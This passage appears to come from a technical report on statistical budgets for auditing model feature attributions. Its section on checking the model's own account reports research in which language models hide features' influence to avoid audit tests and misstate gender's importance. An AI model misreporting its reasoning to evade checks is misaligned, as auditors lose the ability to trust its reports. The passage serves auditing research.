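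The next table gives the variance as a multiple of the variance from spending the same money on the audited model alone. A correlation of 0.67 corresponds to the median r² of 0.451 in *Surrogate Fidelity*. That r² compares attributions across many prompts, while ρ compares single-call estimates for one prompt, so 0.67 is only a rough guide to ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Proxy free | Proxy at 1/80 of the price | Proxy at 1/10 of the price |
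|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The correction does not help if ρ is below about 0.26 at a price ratio of 1/80, or below 0.65 at 1/10. The auditor can estimate ρ from a pilot of 50 paired calls, which would measure a correlation of 0.9 to within about 0.05. The auditor can also calculate c from the pilot, because calculating it from the same calls used for the correction would introduce a small bias.

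A high correlation can overstate how much the proxy helps if the auditor could have removed the shared variation without it. When both models give the original answer a probability of about 0.9 on most inputs, X and Y are strongly correlated because they contain the same weights and nearly the same average. Subtracting a constant removes that part without running the proxy. Likewise, KernelSHAP already removes whatever an additive function can explain. An auditor who would otherwise use KernelSHAP should therefore measure the correlation between the two models' residuals after an additive fit. The proxy adds little if the models are similar only in the effects of individual passages and not in how the passages interact.

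Random answers also weaken the correction. In the earlier example of an interface that returns only text, the recorded answers had nine times the variance of the underlying probabilities. Proxy scores with a correlation of 0.9 with those probabilities would have a correlation of only 0.3 with the recorded answers. At a price ratio of 1/80, the correction would then reduce the variance by about 1%.

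## What an audit can claim within a budget

An auditor who has chosen an estimator and a model to call still has to divide the calls among inputs, and all the error formulas so far describe a single input. A regulator and a rejected loan applicant need different audits, because the regulator usually wants to know whether a lender's model uses gender in general, while the applicant wants to know whether it mattered in her case.

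### One decision or a whole population

Let φ_i(x) be the attribution of feature i for input x, and let ω² be its variance across the population of inputs. The auditor draws K inputs at random and makes m calls on each, so the total is B = Km. If sampling coalitions gives each estimate a variance of σ²/m, the average of the K estimates has variance

$$\frac1K\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)=\frac{\omega^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

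The first term falls as K grows, while the second depends only on the total number of calls. To estimate a population average, the auditor should therefore use as many inputs as possible, each with as few calls as the estimator allows.

The table shows different ways to divide 10,000 calls when estimating one feature's Shapley value. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.05 across inputs for the value and 0.1 within each input for the feature's marginal contributions, each of which takes two calls.

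| Inputs | Contributions per input | Standard error, population average | Standard error, each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.050 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.016 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0052 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0021 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.10 |

If the auditor uses all the calls on one applicant, the audit estimates that applicant's attribution to within about 0.003 but reveals little about anyone else. Dividing the calls among 5,000 applicants, two each, gives the population average to within about the same margin but can't explain any single refusal.

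Regression needs more calls per input because it has to determine n coefficients first. If its variance is σ²/(m − n), the best number of calls per input is

$$m=n+\frac{\sigma}{\omega}\sqrt n$$

For KernelSHAP with a hundred features, a residual standard deviation of 0.1 and the same ω, this gives about 164 calls per input, so 10,000 calls cover 61 inputs. The standard error of each population average is then 0.008, five times the error in the table's last row, but the same calls cover all hundred features.

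Researchers who measure the accuracy of language models must similarly choose between asking new questions and repeating the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) considers a case where answers score 0 or 1 and the questions' difficulty is spread evenly. Sampling a second answer to every question reduces the variance of the accuracy estimate by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Using the same number of calls to ask twice as many questions once each would halve it.

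Repeats are more useful when there are no more inputs to draw, or when the auditor compares two models on the same inputs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in these paired comparisons the random variation in answers usually exceeds the variation between questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models was about 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 when repeated answers were also averaged. An auditor who wants to know whether an update changed a model's attributions should use the same inputs and coalitions for both versions.

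The auditor has to calculate the standard error from the spread of the K separate estimates. In the second row of the table, treating all 5,000 contributions as independent would give 0.0016, a tenth of the true standard error. But if the claim concerns a closed list, such as the 200 refusals a lender issued last month, and the audit covers all of them, variation between inputs adds no error.

### Average absolute attributions

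A feature can raise the score for some inputs and lower it for others, so its average attribution may be zero even though it matters. Many studies therefore average absolute values. *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023), for example, measures each feature's importance by its average absolute SHAP value over all sampled cases.

When the attributions are themselves estimates, this practice turns noise into apparent influence, as in Malmqvist's ranking of adjectives. If a feature has no effect and its estimates have a normal error with standard deviation s, the average absolute estimate is

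$$\mathbb E\,|\hat\phi_i|=s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,s$$

With five contributions per input, s is 0.045 and the feature appears to have an influence of 0.036. Adding inputs makes this wrong estimate more stable but doesn't correct it. Over 1,000 inputs, it would be about 42 standard errors from zero.

The auditor can avoid this bias by dividing each input's calls into two independent halves and multiplying the two estimates:

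$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\hat\phi_i^{(1)}(x_k)\,\hat\phi_i^{(2)}(x_k)$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, and the expected product is the mean squared attribution. Suppose a feature raises the score by 0.03 for half the inputs and lowers it by 0.03 for the rest. With 100 inputs and 50 contributions per input, the average product would be 0.0009, nearly ten times its standard error. For a feature with no effect, the average product would be close to zero.

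Sample splitting also helps with a related bias from how a model fits its training data. In tree-based models, features unrelated to the outcome can receive non-zero average importance. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a correction that shrinks the SHAP values from the training data according to how well they agree with values from other data.

### Budgets for one input

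The next table shows what an auditor can learn about one input. The first three result columns are calculated for KernelSHAP, assuming scores between 0 and 1 and a residual standard deviation of 0.1 around the best additive fit. The variance of one attribution is then about 0.067/(m − 20) for 20 features and 0.103/(m − 100) for 100. The margins are for 95% confidence, with a Bonferroni correction where the statement covers several features or pairs.

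The last column gives the smallest threshold that the audit has a 90% chance of showing a feature with no effect to be below. It assumes that the auditor uses every call on that one feature and that the feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Features | Calls | Margin, one named feature | Margin, every feature | Gap needed to order any pair | Smallest threshold, one feature |
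|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0079 | 0.014 | 0.0047 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0035 | 0.0064 | 0.0015 |

A thousand calls are enough to find a dominant feature. A document with an attribution of 0.2 stands out among a hundred, but the auditor can't rank most of the others. If restoring a feature never lowers the score, a hundred attributions average at most 0.01, well within the margin of 0.037. With 20 features, the average can be as high as 0.05, so with the same budget the auditor can distinguish a typical feature from one that does nothing.

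At 10,000 calls, the auditor can either rank the leading features among a hundred, if their attributions differ by at least 0.02, or use the whole budget to show that a protected attribute's Shapley value is below 0.005. At 100,000 calls, an attribution of 0.01 is clearly different from zero, but two features whose attributions differ by 0.005 may still be ranked in the wrong order.

An auditor who needs only the top few features can use StableSHAP, which gives more draws to features with similar scores. When Goldwasser and Hooker spread the same number of draws evenly over the features, in a test on 30 predictions of an income model, the top two or top five were wrong more often, and the error rate frequently exceeded the chosen limit.

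The margins in the first three columns are proportional to the residual standard deviation, so they would be about three times as wide for the yes-or-no answers in the earlier example. An auditor can estimate the residuals from a small pilot of coalitions that the regression didn't use. At the larger budgets, an estimator that models interactions, such as OddSHAP, may give narrower margins than the table shows.

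### Rates and the zero-failure rule

Some audits ask how often something happens, for example how often changing an applicant's name changes the decision. The auditor draws K applications at random, checks each one and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^K. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

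$$p\le1-0.05^{1/K}\approx\frac3K$$

With no failures in 300 random inputs, the rate is therefore at most about 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 1.6%. The number of inputs that a budget covers depends on the check:

| Check on each input | Calls per input | 1,000 calls | 10,000 calls | 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and one changed name | 2 | 500 inputs, 0.6% | 5,000 inputs, 0.06% | 50,000 inputs, 0.006% |
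| Leave-one-out on 20 features | 21 | 47 inputs, 6.2% | 476 inputs, 0.63% | 4,761 inputs, 0.063% |
| Shapley value below 0.01 | 2,160 | none | 4 inputs, 53% | 46 inputs, 6.3% |

The percentages are upper limits on the failure rate if every check passes, and they assume that no check misses a failure. If a check detects a failing input only with probability q, the limit becomes

$$p\le\frac{1-0.05^{1/K}}{q}$$

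With q = 0.5, a clean result on 300 inputs limits the rate only to at most 2%, and with q = 0.1, only to at most 10%. q can easily be low when answers vary. For example, if changing a name changes the decision in one answer out of ten, a single pair of calls will usually miss the effect. The test for a Shapley value below 0.01 also has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing an input whose value is at the threshold.

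An audit can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly reports a failure for 1% of sound inputs, an audit of 300 sound inputs has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor can use fresh calls to repeat each check that reports a failure, but a strict repeat test will also reject some real failures, which lowers q.

### Checking the model's own account

Auditors can also make fewer model calls by asking the model which features influenced its answer and testing only some of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse this as a game. The model gives each feature j an importance p_j between 0 and 1. The true influence Δ_j is the probability that replacing the feature changes the answer. The auditor estimates Δ_j from r replacements and penalises the model by the squared difference between p_j and that estimate.

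The expected charge for a tested feature is

$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+c_j,\qquad c_j=\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}r$$

where c_j comes from noise in the auditor's estimate. If the chance of a test doesn't depend on the report, the model can't avoid c_j, and it does best by reporting Δ_j truthfully.

A natural way to save calls is to test mainly the features that the model calls important. Suppose the auditor makes b tests and allocates them in proportion to the reported importance. The expected payoff becomes

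$$-\sum_j\frac{b\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}\Big[(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+c_j\Big]$$

A model that reports zero importance for every feature is never tested and incurs no loss, while a truthful model still incurs a loss from the auditor's noise whenever a feature changes the answer only some of the time. Truthful reporting is therefore not the unique best choice if at least two features have such intermediate influence, which is the paper's first proposition. The second proposition is that a bonus for each tested feature creates the opposite incentive. With a bonus β, the model can gain by reporting an importance between 0 and √β for a feature that has no influence.

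The remedy is a floor, a share α of the tests that the auditor spreads over all features regardless of the report. Truthful reporting then beats reporting all zeros if

$$\alpha>\frac1{1+A},\qquad A=\frac{\big(\sum_j\Delta_j\big)\big(\sum_j\Delta_j^2\big)}{n\sum_j\Delta_jc_j}$$

The theorem doesn't rule out reports that distort only some of the importances, so Zhang and colleagues computed the best report numerically for 4,000 cases. Under proportional testing, a payoff-maximising agent reported 36.9% of features as zero when they had some influence. About 98% of its reports were truthful with a 10% floor, and all were truthful when the tests were fully independent of the report.

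A 10% floor may not be enough when many features have intermediate influence. If every Δ_j is 0.5, the threshold simplifies to 1/(1 + r), which is 25% for three replacements. A 10% floor would be enough only with more than nine replacements. The floor did better in the 4,000 cases, probably because most of the measured influences were close to 0 or 1.

The researchers also tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on four question sets. When the prompt listed the expected reward of each possible report, the models almost always hid influence under proportional testing and reported truthfully under independent testing. Without those figures, they chose the truthful report much less often. The first result mostly shows that the models can pick the largest number from a list. There is weaker evidence that they would work out the strategy themselves, although their reports moved in the predicted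 direction over repeated rounds with feedback.

Misleading reports also occurred without any incentive. Asked whether Helen or John was good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave gender an importance of zero, yet changing the gender changed its answer. Proportional testing would never have checked gender, because its reported importance was zero.

The experiments used three replacements per feature, for about 14,000 calls per model. That is enough to create an incentive, but the estimates are noisy, with a standard error of 0.29 when Δ_j = 0.5. A feature that changes the answer in 20% of replacements has a 51% chance of showing no effect in three tries. By the zero-failure rule, three tries with no effect only bound Δ_j at 63%. In one question set, the only replacement was deleting a fact, so if the model's answers were deterministic, three calls would repeat the same test.

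A small floor also gives little information about any particular feature. With a hundred features, ten tests per input and a 10% floor, a feature the model reports as unimportant has a 1% chance of being tested on each input, so the auditor would test it about three times over 300 inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more of the floor to features known to be critical. An auditor concerned about a protected attribute should probably test it on every input.

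### Choosing informative inputs

Random inputs are simple to analyse, but some tell the auditor more than others. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use this to measure a fairness gap with fewer calls. They compare two groups by how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, a measure called AUC. Their method, BAFA, works as follows:

1. Score a small sample that represents both groups.
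2. Train two small language models that both reproduce the scores so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest.
3. Report the range between the two gaps.
4. Score the inputs on which the two small models disagree most, and repeat from step 2.

The table gives the calls needed before the average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling | Ratio |
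|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4 |

The 41-fold saving comes from a favourable case. The researchers had built a large gap of about 0.14 into the classifier, and the classifier and the small models were all versions of BERT, an older language model. The results for GPT-4.1 mini are a better guide to a commercial audit, and in those BAFA did worse than the simpler methods for the first 100 to 120 calls.

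An auditor can't observe when the error falls below the target, so they have to use the reported range to decide when to stop. On the hate-speech data, the range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. Coverage was lower for GPT-4.1 mini, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the small models differ so much from the audited one. Retraining the small models also takes a lot of computing time, which could outweigh the savings if calls are fast and cheap.

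### A test with planted rules

Neither study shows whether a typical attribution budget finds the features that decide an output. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested this with rules whose answer he knew. The models he audited return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing text. Each prompt contained a routine medical note and an instruction, for example to classify the case as urgent if the note mentions the code word "saffron".

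Delaunay explained up to six cases per rule type for each of six models, using only cases where the model had followed the rule. LIME and KernelSHAP used up to 512 coalitions per explanation. The table gives the precision with which each method's top-ranked words matched the code words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
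| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Both of two code words | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.97 |

Leave-one-out and LIME fail where one code word can stand in for another, as with the duplicated passages.

These results support using about 500 calls to find a dominant feature in a short text, but not to rank weak features. The planted words raised the probability from below 0.02, usually to above 0.95, and one of the published notes has only 15 words. On ordinary text, the rankings from one version of KernelSHAP at 512 coalitions had a correlation of 0.86 with those at 1,024, so parts of the ranking were still changing.

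In a separate test of whether the models could recognise attacks hidden in prompts, Delaunay found that the larger models raised no false alarms on 150 harmless queries. He reports a 95% interval from 0% to 2.4%. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 2.0% because it puts the whole 5% error allowance on that limit. Half of the queries were deliberately difficult, so neither figure estimates the false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

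### Letting the owner run most of the calls

The model's owner can usually run it for less than an outside auditor can, but has a reason to misreport the results. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the owner can do most of the work without the auditor having to trust it. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The owner fixes the model and the rule for judging its outputs.
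2. The auditor selects a large random set of inputs.
3. The owner evaluates all of them and submits every result.
4. The auditor picks a few at random and evaluates them independently.

If the owner's reported rate differs from the true rate on the set by g, at least a fraction g of the submitted results must be wrong. By the zero-failure rule, about 3/g random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong result, so the auditor needs about 300 checks for g = 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, the owner has to evaluate about 18,400 inputs for the rate on the set to be within 0.01 of the population rate with 95% confidence. Without the owner's help, the auditor would have to run all of those evaluations. With it, the combined margin widens to 0.02, with up to a 10% chance of error.

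The method applies to any average of a bounded score. It could certify how often changing a name changes the decision. It could also certify a population-average Shapley value if each item in the set pairs one input with one random coalition. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations can't be much lower for either party. Their results are theoretical, and they report no trial with a real company.

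The order of the steps is essential because an owner who knows in advance which results the auditor will check can falsify the others, and one who sees the inputs before fixing the model can tune it to them. Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving the inputs from a public random value, such as a lottery result, after the owner has fixed the model. Several auditors can then reuse the same set of evaluations.

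Random answers complicate the checks because an honest owner's results will sometimes differ from the auditor's. A more tolerant version of the protocol allows for this only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two parties' scores differ by 0.02 on average, the auditor can't use it to detect a false claim that is off by less than 0.04.

### Problems that more calls do not solve

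All these limits apply only to the population from which the auditor drew the inputs. An auditor who tests 300 benchmark questions can't establish anything certain about a lender's customers. Even a random sample of real customers may contain few members of a small group. A group that makes up 5% of a 300-person sample has only 15 members, and if the auditor finds no failures among them, the upper limit on the group's failure rate is still 18%.

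An auditor can generate as many inputs from each group as they want, but these may not resemble real ones. Couteau and colleagues calculate how far this can distort a result. If the probability of any event differs by at most 0.02 between the generated and real distributions, an overall failure rate can be wrong by at most 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated inputs, their bound on the error is 50 percentage points. Their protocol doesn't check how close the two distributions are.

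Unnatural masked text is a separate problem, because a representative prompt is no longer representative once half its words are gone. Delaunay found that replacing words with a mask symbol produced less faithful explanations than deleting them, probably because the models had not seen the symbol in training. When Zhang and colleagues compared different ways of replacing the same feature, average scores changed little, but the estimated influence of individual features changed noticeably. An auditor who plans to make a claim about a particular feature should therefore repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, even if this halves the number of inputs tested.

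A model can also change during the audit. Suppose the provider updates it halfway through, and every score rises by 0.05. If the auditor scores the coalitions in random order, this adds about 6% to a residual variance of 0.01. If the auditor has instead sorted the masks by their openings to benefit from caching, all the masks that keep the first sentence may come after the update, and the sentence would appear to have an influence of 0.05. Random order prevents this but loses some of the savings from caching. Scoring the full and empty inputs several times during the audit helps reveal a change.

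The software that runs the model can have similar effects. Delaunay found that putting two questions in one request changed 15% of one model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For another model, the problem disappeared when he updated the software that ran it. An auditor should therefore avoid combining questions to save calls, and should record the model's name and, where possible, the software version.
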